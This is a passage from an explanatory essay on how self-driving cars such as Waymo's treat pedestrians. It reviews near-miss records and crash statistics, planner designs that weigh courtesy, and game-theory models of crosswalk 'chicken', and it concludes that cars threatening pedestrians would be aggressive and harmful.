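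Excessive caution can also injure people. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after receiving two reports of motorcycles running into the back of Zoox cars that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). Sudden braking has also hurt Waymo's own test drivers, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor.

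A car that stops does not always help the person it stops for. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes the "halting problem", a name Brown and colleagues chose after studying videos of self-driving cars in traffic. When such a car stops, other people often can't tell whether it is yielding to them or has stopped for another reason. If it always gives way, some pedestrians may also learn to exploit it.

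However, most of these problems come from stopping abruptly or for no visible reason. A car that begins to slow 61 metres before a crosswalk can stop from 35 mph at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, which gives the pedestrian and the driver behind several seconds' notice. Ludwick's manoeuvre around the truck doesn't disadvantage pedestrians if the oncoming lane is clear. His argument therefore justifies more assertiveness around obstacles and in traffic than at crosswalks.

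Pedestrians sometimes hold up a car for a long time. One commenter on Slashdot described a Waymo that waited at a three-way stop for at least five minutes, with other cars stuck too, while a crowd walked to a parking garage. Many human drivers would have edged forward, which ISO 39003 says a car should not do. Another commenter asked why a few people in cars should go before a crowd on foot, which seems a fair question. A traffic light or a steward would probably be a better remedy at such a place, and would help human drivers too.

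### Close calls in public records

In June 2026, CNN (2026) broadcast an investigation based on public records, including police reports, calls for service and city council meetings. It found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos mishandled everyday situations and put pedestrians, passengers or others in potential danger. Many complaints came from San Francisco, where, according to SFist, residents described close calls involving cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. Some records concerned failures to yield to pedestrians.

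Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides, which number more than half a million a week. At that pace, even 900 incidents in a year would amount to about one in every 29,000 rides. But the real number of incidents could be many times higher, because most people startled by a car don't call the police, and CNN points out that federal and state rules do not require Waymo to fully track near misses. Nobody outside the company can tell how many there are.

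Crossing guards are better placed than most people to notice how Waymos behave at crosswalks. NBC News interviewed 30 of them at more than 20 San Francisco schools, and one in four reported a close call with a Waymo in the crosswalk, according to 404 Media. Each of those seven or eight guards may have watched a great many Waymos go by, so we can't calculate a rate from their reports either. But the reports do suggest that close calls also happen beyond Fowler's street.

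Similar reports have continued since the CNN broadcast. In August 2026 a Waymo narrowly avoided a toddler in a San Francisco crosswalk, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), another AI-generated entry.

### The injury figures and their critics

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Over that distance, it reports 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 84% fewer involving cyclists. The comparison is with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and it includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

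The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They excluded minor scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In San Francisco, its overall crash rate was only 35% lower. IIHS's summary has no separate figures for pedestrians or cyclists, so Waymo's own analysis is still the best evidence for those groups.

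Human drivers in general may also be too easy a comparison, because they include people who are drunk or half asleep, while robotaxis mostly compete with professionals. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York and the advocacy group Open Plans instead compared Waymo with the city's for-hire drivers. Nessen (2026) writes in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that they reported Waymos were involved in crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the for-hire rate. Across all injury crashes, they found Waymo's rate was about 67% lower.

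The alarming figure depended on only three Waymo crashes nationwide. In one of them, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit the queue (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Without that crash, the ratio would have fallen from 1.5 to about 1, but a fair comparison would also have to exclude crashes for which the for-hire drivers were not to blame.

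The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire crashes, so the ratio of 1.5 is no longer valid evidence. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary record encouraging. It still recommends professional drivers as the benchmark, and the retraction does not undermine that recommendation.

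Other critics look at whole cities. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. That is an increase of about 0.4%, not the 2.6% given in the article, and we can learn little about one fleet from a citywide total. The journalist David Zipper makes a better point in the same article. If robotaxis lead people to travel more by car, or draw them away from public transport, total crashes could rise even though each mile is safer.

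Streetsblog also reports a complaint that Waymos regularly pull into bicycle lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. Christopher White, head of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, says the company told advocates that expecting otherwise was "too high a bar" because customers expect to be dropped there. One cyclist is suing over a February 2025 crash that allegedly involved two Waymos, one of which had pulled over in the bicycle lane. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo had not reported some serious incidents to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and it cites this case as an example of how slowly such crashes come to light.

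### What crash rates leave out

Suppose two fleets each meet a million people who have put one foot on a crosswalk. One fleet stops for all of them, while the other drives past 700,000, who step back and wait. If neither fleet hits anybody, both have a crash rate of zero. The second case happened on a small scale at Fowler's crosswalk, where Waymo's cars failed to yield more than a dozen times and injured nobody.

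Pedestrians' behavior also affects the crash rate. If people learn that a certain kind of car may not stop, they will keep out of its way, and it will have fewer crashes. Fowler's family concluded that the safest place around a self-driving car is inside it. A company could read the lack of injuries that results from such caution as a sign that its cars treat people well.

A large reduction in crashes also does not show what caused it. A self-driving car is never drunk and never looks at a phone, and that alone might prevent many of the crashes in the human benchmark, even if the car is no more considerate at a crosswalk than an ordinary sober driver.

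The figures still limit how much physical harm the change in driving style can have done. If assertive Waymos were injuring pedestrians at anything like the human rate, a 93% reduction would be hard to sustain. But the 93% figure covers several years of driving. Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025, so only about 50 million of the 220 million were driven after Ludwick's statement, and a moderate worsening in the latest months might not show up in the total.

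Waymo could answer the question about courtesy much more directly than any outsider. It could use its cars' logs to calculate a yielding rate for every crosswalk it serves, though it would lack a similar record of human drivers for comparison. Lawmakers in Arizona proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed, according to SFist. Even that rule might not have covered the experience of Fowler, who waited in the crosswalk while the cars went past and may never have had a near miss.

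## A planner that counts the inconvenience it causes

A cost function can include the time that someone like Fowler spends waiting in a crosswalk. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this.

The researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought better planning software was making cars ruder. Older planners predicted where people were going and kept the car out of their way, which made it timid. Newer ones also predict how people will react to the car, so they can calculate that others will give way if it cuts in or inches forward.

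Cars can make pedestrians give way too. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) describes simulated pedestrians who yielded more than 60% of the time when a car was less than 5 metres away and had an initial speed above 2.5 metres a second. They were also more likely to yield if the car was accelerating at close range. These results come from a computer model, but a planner that used such a model and minimised only its own delay would have a reason to accelerate towards someone.

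### The courtesy term

Sun's planner considers many possible plans for the next moment. For each one, it predicts how the other person would respond, assuming that she does whatever is best for her, and calculates what the encounter would cost her in safety, speed, comfort and progress. It then compares this with her cost in some alternative situation, the baseline:

courtesy term = max(0, her cost under the car's plan − her cost under the baseline)

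total cost = the car's own cost + weight × courtesy term

The car picks the plan with the lowest total penalty, which includes a weighted penalty for inconveniencing others, then carries out the first step and plans again. If the weight is zero, the car ignores the inconvenience it causes. The weight has no upper limit, and Sun and colleagues suggest that developers might make cars more courteous than human drivers, particularly when nobody is on board.

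The term never falls below zero, so the car gets no credit for leaving her better off than the baseline. The researchers base this on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They tried three baselines:

- car absent: what she could have done if the car had not been there
- car helping: what she could have done if the car had been there only to help her
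- carrying on: what she could have done if the car had kept doing what it was already doing

Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at about the same time. If the car goes first, the pedestrian loses 4 seconds. If the car yields, it loses 3 seconds and the pedestrian loses none. The planner counts each lost second as one penalty point.

With the "car absent" baseline, she would have crossed without waiting. Going first therefore carries a penalty of 4 times the weight, while yielding carries a penalty of 3, so the car yields when the weight exceeds 0.75. The "car helping" baseline gives the same result, because a helpful car would have let her go.

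With the "carrying on" baseline, she would have waited 4 seconds anyway. The car makes her no worse off by going first, so the courtesy term is zero. Yielding still carries a 3-point penalty for the car, so it never yields, even if the courtesy term has a weight of a million.

The main ethical choice is the baseline rather than the weight. The weight fixes how many seconds of the passenger's time one of the pedestrian's is worth, but the baseline determines whether her seconds count at all. A "carrying on" baseline assumes the car is entitled to keep moving as it is. That is wrong at a zebra crossing once she has priority, but reasonable when the car has a green light. There, a "car absent" baseline could make the car brake for people who are waiting for their own signal. A better baseline might be what she could have done if the car had behaved as it should, but then developers must decide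 who should go first before they can use the formula.

Subtracting the baseline also has less effect than it seems to, because her baseline cost is the same for every plan the car is considering. The subtraction can change which plan has the lowest cost only through the floor at zero. With "car helping", the floor never matters, because no plan can leave her better off than a car devoted to her. The planner then makes the same choices as if it added her whole cost, an option that Sun and colleagues rejected as likely to be too conservative. The same is true of "car absent" unless the car can actively help her. In the crossing example, the floor applies only with "carrying on", where it favours the car.

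### What the simulated cars did

Sun and colleagues tested the planner with a simulated human driver on simulated roads at one-tenth scale. In one test, a selfish car changed lanes just in front of her and made her brake. As the researchers raised the weight on courtesy, the car left a larger gap, until she could keep her speed. When she was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her instead. At an intersection, a selfish car turned left across her path and forced her to brake, while a courteous one waited for her to pass.

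The choice of baseline made no difference in these tests, because the human driver would have driven on undisturbed under all three. The researchers therefore simulated a driver turning right as the self-driving car approached from her left. The courteous car went first under the "carrying on" baseline, but under the other two it slowed and let her turn, as in the crossing example.

The strangest result came on a two-way road where an obstacle blocked the self-driving car's lane. The courteous car waited for an oncoming human driver to pass. When the researchers added another car behind it, the courteous car backed up to keep that car out of the oncoming driver's way. It did this because they had programmed it to be courteous only to her. They admit that backing up may not be practical on a real road.

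Extending courtesy to everyone creates a different problem. Suppose three cars are queuing behind the one at the crossing, and each loses 3 seconds if the first car yields. The penalty for yielding is now 3 points plus 9 times the weight, while the penalty for going first is still 4 times the weight. The car therefore never yields, however much weight its developers give to courtesy. On a busy road, this formula would keep a lone pedestrian waiting at the kerb to avoid delaying the traffic. Sun and colleagues recognise that being courteous to many people at once is difficult, and leave it to future work.

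### Learning the weight from human drivers

The researchers also asked whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle movements filmed from surrounding buildings. Using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function that would explain people's behaviour, they fitted two functions. One had terms for speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the other added courtesy.

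Adding a term nearly always helps a function fit the data it was tuned on, so the researchers used 100 lane changes for fitting and kept 53 for testing. On those 53, the courteous function produced paths closer to the ones people had driven and left more room for the driver behind. This is decent evidence that drivers consider the people they merge in front of. Some of it may be self-interest, since leaving room also makes a driver less likely to be hit from behind, and the function's simple measure of how close the cars are may not capture that fully.

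The fitted weight was about 98,900, but its size depends on the units of the other terms, so it doesn't show that the drivers were unusually courteous. It also can't be applied to a pedestrian crossing, because everyone in the data was driving. Sun and colleagues warn that a cost function learned from human drivers might not be what we want a car to follow, and say that the right weight is still hard to set.

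### Social value orientation

Psychologists have another measure of how people weigh their own interests against those of others, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle:

value of a plan = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other person's reward

At 0°, a driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45°, both rewards count equally, and at 90°, only the other person's counts. At −45°, the driver is competitive and benefits from the other person's loss.

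In the crossing example, going first has a value of −4 × sin(angle) and yielding has a value of −3 × cos(angle). The car yields when the tangent of the angle exceeds 0.75, or above about 37°. The tangent plays the same role as Sun's weight with the "car absent" baseline, so 45° corresponds to a weight of 1.

*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combined the two approaches by replacing the other person's cost with a courtesy term. It limits the angle to between 0° and 45°, so another person's inconvenience never counts for more than the car's own cost. In the crossing example, with the "car absent" baseline, the car yields in only 8 degrees of that range.

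Dividing rewards into "own" and "other" can also be difficult. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both parties. If a developer counted a collision only as the car's own loss, a perfectly altruistic car would give it no weight. Schwarting and colleagues guard against this by requiring every plan to satisfy a safety constraint, whatever the angle.

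They used the angle mainly to predict what human drivers would do. Their software works out the path a driver would take at each of several angles, and picks the angle that best matches the driver's movements so far. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own.

The researchers tested this on 92 merges on US Highway 101, also from NGSIM. They measured how much it reduced the error in predicting the cars' positions, compared with a simple method that treats other drivers as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Assuming that every driver was egoistic reduced the error by 5%, using the best fixed angle for each encounter reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle continually reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for drivers who were not simply egoistic.

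Merging drivers tended to be more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but the estimated angles could change during a merge. In one case, a driver first refused to make room, then dropped back to let the other car in, and closed the gap again afterwards. The estimate went from egoistic to more prosocial and back. Because it changed twice in one merge, it describes the manoeuvre better than the driver's character.

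Predicting drivers well also doesn't settle which angle a self-driving car should have. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable, but also that the user could set the angle, or that the car could become more competitive when merging. A passenger who is late for work would choose a more selfish setting, and the person on the crossing would be worse off.

### Planners that meet pedestrians

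*Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applied Schwarting's formula to a car meeting a pedestrian. It kept the angle between 0° and 90°, which rules out a car that competes with the pedestrian. More recent studies have also tested planners with people, though in a game and a simulator rather than on a street.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another a car. Players gained 50 points for crossing first and lost points for the time they spent changing speed. In a collision, the driver lost 100 points and the pedestrian 150. From 3,456 encounters, the researchers calculated each player's social value orientation, expressed as an angle, moment by moment. Encounters went best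 when the two players' angles soon added up to about 90°, with one player claiming priority and the other yielding. When the sum was lower, both pressed on, and when it was higher, both held back. So no single angle is best for a car, and a very courteous car that meets a very courteous pedestrian may leave both waiting.

The researchers then gave a large language model three principles drawn from these encounters: make the outcome predictable early, complement the other player's orientation, and respect whoever has the advantage. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a smaller policy to copy its decisions. When people played with this policy, the two players' combined score was 43% higher than that of human pairs. But it was only 12% higher than when people played with a policy copied from a model told to prioritize avoiding collisions, so much of the gain came from caution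 alone.

The principle about advantage is a poor guide to real crossings. In the game, the advantage depended partly on who started closer or faster. Even from equal starts, the car was more likely to go first, which the researchers attribute to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. The policy therefore learned, in part, that whoever would be hurt more should give way. That may accurately predict what people do, but under the Highway Code, drivers should give way to pedestrians at a zebra crossing.

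Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving in Mixed Urban Traffic*, tested a planner with no courtesy term. Its cost function covers ride comfort, the car's preferred speed and safety around the pedestrian, but not her delay. The planner estimates the probability that she will cross as 1 / (1 + e^(c − t)), where t is how many seconds before the car she would reach the point where their paths meet, and c is a number for how cautious she is. With a lead of 3 seconds, a bold pedestrian (c = 1) has an 88% chance of crossing and a cautious one (c = 5) has 12%.

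The planner uses this estimate to scale the penalty for getting close to her and the minimum distance it must keep. So it seems that a hesitant pedestrian could get less room than a bold one. Waymo's cars similarly stopped for Fowler when he darted out but often didn't when he stood and looked.

Varga and colleagues had 25 people cross in front of a projected car in a simulator, where they could move freely. The planner generally finished the encounters sooner than a conservative one that ignored pedestrians' intentions, but with smaller safety margins. Participants still tended to rate it more highly, which suggests people do not always feel better treated by a more cautious car. However, a simpler rule-based planner that also estimated intentions did about as well, and none of the planners counted the pedestrian's wait. Neither this experiment nor Yang's included cyclists.

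### Whose estimate, and what price for a fright

All these formulas rely on the car's estimate of how much an encounter inconveniences somebody else. Sun and colleagues assume that the car has the other person's correct cost function. If the car estimates that the pedestrian will lose 2 seconds when she will really lose 4, it yields only when the weight exceeds 1.5, twice the correct threshold. Errors like this may mostly affect the people developers understand least, such as someone on crutches who needs much longer to get going again after stopping.

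A planner can try to assess an encounter from the pedestrian's point of view. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from the point of view of any road user, and reports that the risk others face generally differs from the risk from the car's own point of view. The car drove conservatively when others would have found its planned actions hard to predict. The paper concerns risk rather than waiting time, but the same approach would make sense for courtesy, since a pedestrian who can't tell what a car will do has to allow for the worst.

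Alarm is harder to estimate than delay, and nobody has a good way to convert it into seconds of delay. The Waymo that accelerated behind Marc Schreiber while he was still on the crosswalk did not delay him at all, so a courtesy term that counted only lost time would have been zero. If waiting until he reached the kerb would have delayed the passenger by 3 seconds, a car with a weight of 1 would have waited only if its developers had counted his alarm as more than 3 seconds of delay.

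Engineers assign numerical penalties to delay and injury when they build simulations. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) deducts 0.2 points for every second a simulated pedestrian takes to cross and 120 points if she is hit, which makes a collision as bad as ten minutes of delay. It also includes a reward term for her dislike of threatening closeness, which it calls a coarse proxy. Numbers like these can make a simulated pedestrian move realistically, but they would be an absurd measure of what a real pedestrian's injuries or fears are worth.

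Developers could instead penalize the car for breaking a rule, so that they don't have to estimate the pedestrian's feelings. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) does this with simulated drivers, who lose 0.5 points per second of delay and 30 for failing to yield to a nearby pedestrian at a zebra crossing. In the crossing example, such a driver would lose 1.5 points by yielding and 30 by going first, so the driver yields. But the penalty is the same however long the pedestrian then waits, and a long enough delay to the driver could still outweigh it. A ranking avoids such trade-offs, and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) mentions an earlier planner that reduces the risk to road users in order of priority instead of adding up weighted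 penalties.

If a planner gives a lot of weight to the inconvenience it causes, pedestrians who know that the car will yield may take advantage of it. Experiments such as *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) try to measure this.

### Counting violations of right of way

In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object to labelling drivers as altruists or egoists based on how they drive. Someone who cuts in may be rushing to an emergency, and the researchers think it unfair to judge a driver's ethics from data alone. They propose instead counting how often a driver violates other people's right of way.

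This is a good objection to inferring a driver's character from an angle, and the driver who changed orientation twice in one merge supports it. The objection is weaker when developers choose an angle for their own car, because they are setting a policy rather than judging anyone. Another advantage of counting violations is that an outsider could do it from a recording, without knowing what anyone wanted.

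Wang and colleagues define a protected area in front of each vehicle, as wide as the vehicle and roughly as long as its stopping distance, which they shorten in dense traffic. A car violates another's right of way by entering this area. In simulated city traffic, their planner committed 1.8 violations on average, while four other planners committed between 5.6 and 9.8. It also drove slightly faster than any of them. But the researchers had trained it to avoid entering protected areas, and they did not test a version without that part of the training, so it is unclear how much that part contributed to the results.

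The planner was tested only among cars, and its definition of a protected area would work badly for pedestrians. On a clear road, a car travelling at 30 mph that can brake at 6 metres per second squared has a protected area 15 metres long. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second and can stop at 2 metres per second squared has one about half a metre long, and it shrinks to zero when she stands still at the kerb. The faster and heavier road user therefore gets more protection. Developers could fix this by protecting the whole crossing whenever a pedestrian has priority on it.

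The count of legal violations is also added to a weighted sum with safety, efficiency and comfort, so the planner can still choose a violation if it saves enough time. The count can also miss discourtesy altogether. If a British driver passes a pedestrian who is still on the kerb at a zebra crossing, the count would be zero, while a courtesy term with the "car absent" baseline would include her 4-second delay.

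## Pedestrians who test the car: the game of chicken

A self-driving car that gives way to everybody could end up unable to move. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan in 2050, gridlocked because people cross wherever they like in front of self-driving cars that always stop.

Adam Millard-Ball, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compares a meeting at a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today the pedestrian usually loses. She often waits even when she has priority, because a collision would hurt her far more than the driver, and he might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car doesn't get drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so she can step out in front of it as long as it has room to brake. Cyclists could likewise ride in the middle of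 the lane without worrying about the car behind.

A self-driving car can yield only if it has room to brake. At 30 mph it needs 15 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead is in danger even if the car is programmed to yield. At 20 mph it needs less than 7 metres. Pedestrians would therefore gain the most power on slow streets.

This was a thought experiment that Millard-Ball had not tried himself. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* quotes him as saying he wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always saw the cars "a bit too late".

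### The price of waiting

Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach the same point together, and each must decide at once whether to go or wait. If she waits, she loses some time, T. If both go, they collide, which costs her C. Both costs are in seconds, so C is the amount of time she would give up to avoid being hit. If she goes and the car waits, she loses nothing. Let p be the probability that the car goes:

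her expected loss if she goes = p × C

her loss if she waits = T

She is indifferent between waiting and going when p = T/C, which is 1 in 10,000 if T is 5 seconds and C is 50,000 seconds. She does better to wait if the car goes more often than this, and to go if it goes less often. If p is zero, she risks nothing by going, so she always goes. A car that meets a steady stream of people like her never moves, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem".

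The same formula explains why pedestrians wait for human drivers. They wait because they think one driver in a few thousand may not be looking, not because they think drivers want to hit them.

The threshold depends heavily on C, and 50,000 seconds is less than 14 hours, which is too little time to equate with a serious injury. If C were 50 million seconds, or about 19 months, the threshold would be 1 in 10 million. It would be hard to show that any car's sensors and brakes are that reliable, so a pedestrian who did this calculation would keep waiting, even for a car designed always to stop. Millard-Ball's prediction therefore holds only if people treat a very reliable car as perfectly reliable. That seems plausible, since most people treat lifts this way.

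### Chicken in small steps

Real pedestrians and drivers watch each other and keep adjusting their decisions. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as Sequential Chicken, a game that divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can't stop or swerve, and they can signal only through their positions. If they reach the crossing point together, both incur a collision penalty. Otherwise, each incurs only a penalty for the time taken.

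The value of any position depends on the positions that could follow it, so the software works backwards from the crossing point. Each turn becomes an ordinary game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the next positions. In the solution, both players choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how close they are.

If the car and the pedestrian are equally far from the point where their paths cross, neither is likely to slow down at first. The probability that each slows on any one turn then rises towards one half as they get closer. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. But the probability that one of them has yielded never quite reaches 1, so the best strategy for both includes a small chance of a collision. Fox and colleagues see this as a reason to look for other ways for cars to signal.

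Often there is no contest, because either the car or the pedestrian will clearly arrive first. Camara, Merat and Fox (2019), in *A heuristic model for pedestrian intention estimation*, analysed recordings of 55 encounters between a car and a pedestrian. A simple rule that compared how far each had left to go predicted 53 of the outcomes by the time the pedestrian reached the kerb. The researchers conclude that about one encounter in 20 may need the full game. Real contests therefore seem fairly rare, but the estimate is rough, because the rule got only 42 right until they multiplied the car's score by 2.15, a number they don't justify.

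Cars also have an advantage in the model. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review by Fanta Camara and Charles Fox, explains that whoever would suffer more from a collision yields more often. Under the one-shot formula, if a frail pedestrian's C is ten times as large as somebody else's, a threat one-tenth as likely is enough to make her wait. A car that exploited this would most easily take priority over the people it could hurt most.

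People may not play chicken as game theory predicts. According to its full title, *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* found that encounters between drivers and pedestrians there "are not in line with the Nash equilibrium".

### Twenty crossings in front of a real vehicle

In early tests described by Camara (2020), people played Sequential Chicken as a board game and then by walking between squares on and near a road. Later tests used virtual reality. Rakshit Soni and Charles Fox tried the model with a physical vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026).

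The experiment used OpenPodcar2, a small one-person vehicle. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking pace. The 27 volunteers had to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly 0.4 metres per second. Each volunteer made 20 crossings of a minute or two each.

A camera on the vehicle tracked the pedestrian. Twice a second, the software estimated when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. If they would arrive at about the same time, it chose "fast" or "slow" (half speed) at random, using the model's probabilities and a collision penalty of 100 seconds. Only the passenger could stop the vehicle for a pedestrian, by releasing a handle that cut the power.

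According to the printed instructions, the vehicle would change speed either to let participants pass or to try to pass in front of them, as a human driver would. If the passenger had to intervene, the participant would count as "dead" and fail that crossing.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were real contests. The probability that a pedestrian had already slowed down rose from around zero at 4 metres from the crossing point to almost 1 at the crossing point, much as the model predicts. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contests. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian won and further away whenever she lost, so this figure doesn't measure how bold pedestrians were.

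The collision penalty that best fitted participants' behaviour was equivalent to losing just 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect it to be millions of seconds in real traffic. They suggest that it was so low because the vehicle was too slow to do much harm, participants knew that someone could stop it, and the model counts a near miss as a collision. The 3 seconds may therefore partly reflect how much participants disliked having the vehicle close to them.

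The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive if he had not been there. Three incidents are weak evidence, but these people behaved as Millard-Ball would expect. They took more risks because they believed somebody would always stop the vehicle.

The experiment does not show that a threat keeps a car moving. To test that, Soni and Fox would have needed to see whether people more often blocked a second vehicle that always gave way. They also compared the data only with versions of their own model that had different penalties for a collision. A simpler rule, such as people slowing more often as the vehicle gets closer, might fit just as well. Their model fitted badly in the last metre, where it predicted that people would slow about half the time but nearly everybody did.

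### Do people take advantage of self-driving cars?

In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) had 36 people deliver pizzas across a busy street in virtual reality. Participants could step into a gap of about three seconds before the next vehicle or wait for the traffic to pass. In urgent rounds, only those who crossed early earned a bonus point. The researchers told all participants that self-driving cars would always stop and that human drivers might not.

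The estimated probability of crossing was 73% when the next vehicle was self-driving and 26% when it had a human driver. But participants could also use a hand gesture to ask a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. In the cases where the risk was equal, 71% crossed in front of self-driving cars and 72% in front of human drivers.

People therefore seem to have responded to the risk, not to whether a machine was driving, as Millard-Ball's argument assumes. But this is poor evidence of bullying, because crossing after a driver has agreed to stop doesn't take advantage of him. The researchers also told participants that self-driving cars always stop, so the study shows what people do once they believe this, but not whether years of sharing streets with robotaxis would convince them of it.

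People may show self-driving cars less consideration than human drivers. When the risk was equal and a mother and child were waiting nearby, participants became less likely to cross in front of human drivers, but not in front of self-driving cars. This was the only statistically significant result among eight comparisons of this kind, so it may be due to chance.

Şahin and colleagues report that people have deliberately stepped in front of cars that seemed driverless, some out of curiosity and some out of aggression. In a virtual-reality study, teenagers stepped back and forth in the road to make the cars react. News reports mention rude gestures and a person pointing a gun, and some companies responded by testing unmarked cars. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and an analysis of video footage as evidence that pedestrians may exploit vehicles that always yield, once they understand how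 the vehicles behave.

These reports show that some people do this, but not how many. On the Sydney campus, many people made way for the small electric vehicle instead, though a person was operating it and the pedestrians may have known that.

A trajectory study, *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, seems to contradict Millard-Ball. It reports that simulated pedestrians gave way in 46% of avoidance manoeuvres with self-driving cars and 37% with human-driven ones. The researchers trained one model on near-conflicts with a self-driving test car and another on near-conflicts with other vehicles, then used each to generate almost 30,000 encounters.

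The models' predicted positions were off by about 0.65 metres on average. That is good for a prediction, but it is more than twice the 0.3-metre step back that the researchers counted as a pedestrian giving way when the vehicle carried on. The difference between self-driving and human-driven cars also looks less convincing when the encounters are split by speed. When the vehicle was slow and the pedestrian fast, both kinds of car gave way about 97% of the time. When the vehicle was fast and the pedestrian slow, pedestrians gave way to self-driving cars 74% of the time and to human-driven cars 78% of the time. The overall difference must come from other combinations of speed, or from how often each combination occurred.

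Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who have learned that the cars will stop, so even a real difference would not refute it. Pedestrians may have been wary of the test car, with its conspicuous sensors, because it was unfamiliar. People in San Francisco also had little reason to expect Waymo's cars always to stop, as Fowler found at his crosswalk.

### Whether the car has to threaten anyone

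A developer who followed Sequential Chicken literally would program a car to drive on occasionally when it could have stopped. Camara and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that the law will have to deal with "credible threats of deliberate harm" so that a company can show in court that its car acted optimally and legally.

Suppose that 2,000 robotaxis each meet 100 pedestrians a day, and that 1% of those pedestrians step out without noticing the car. If the cars drive on in 1 in 10,000 of these cases, they will hit about 73 people a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how even a small probability can injure many people across a fleet. A threat deters only people who know about it, so the people it injures will be those who didn't know, such as small children and people looking at their phones. Distracted human drivers create a similar risk, but not deliberately.

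Developers could try bluffing, with cars that look as if they won't stop but always do. This would frighten people only until they realized the cars always stop, which probably wouldn't take long with 200,000 encounters a day.

Camara and Fox suggest that a smaller penalty could replace the threat of a collision, such as the car coming close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. But a milder penalty has to be much more frequent to work. If a fright is as bad for her as losing 20 seconds, the car must frighten her at least one time in four to offset the 5 seconds she saves by not waiting. If it is only as bad as losing 3 seconds, the figure from Soni and Fox's experiment, frightening her every time would not be enough.

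A car that drives close to a pedestrian to make her give way is driving aggressively, even if a collision is unlikely, because it uses fear to take priority. A gap that amuses a teenager might terrify someone who walks with a stick. Driving close also leaves less room for error if the pedestrian stumbles.

Sound is less clear-cut. A soft chime can tell a pedestrian that there is a car behind her, and she may move aside because she doesn't want to block it. A horn blast that works by startling her is a threat. To tell the two apart, a developer could ask whether the sound would still work if nobody minded hearing it. One early proposal, a small water pistol mounted on the car, fails a similar test because it works only if pedestrians mind getting wet.

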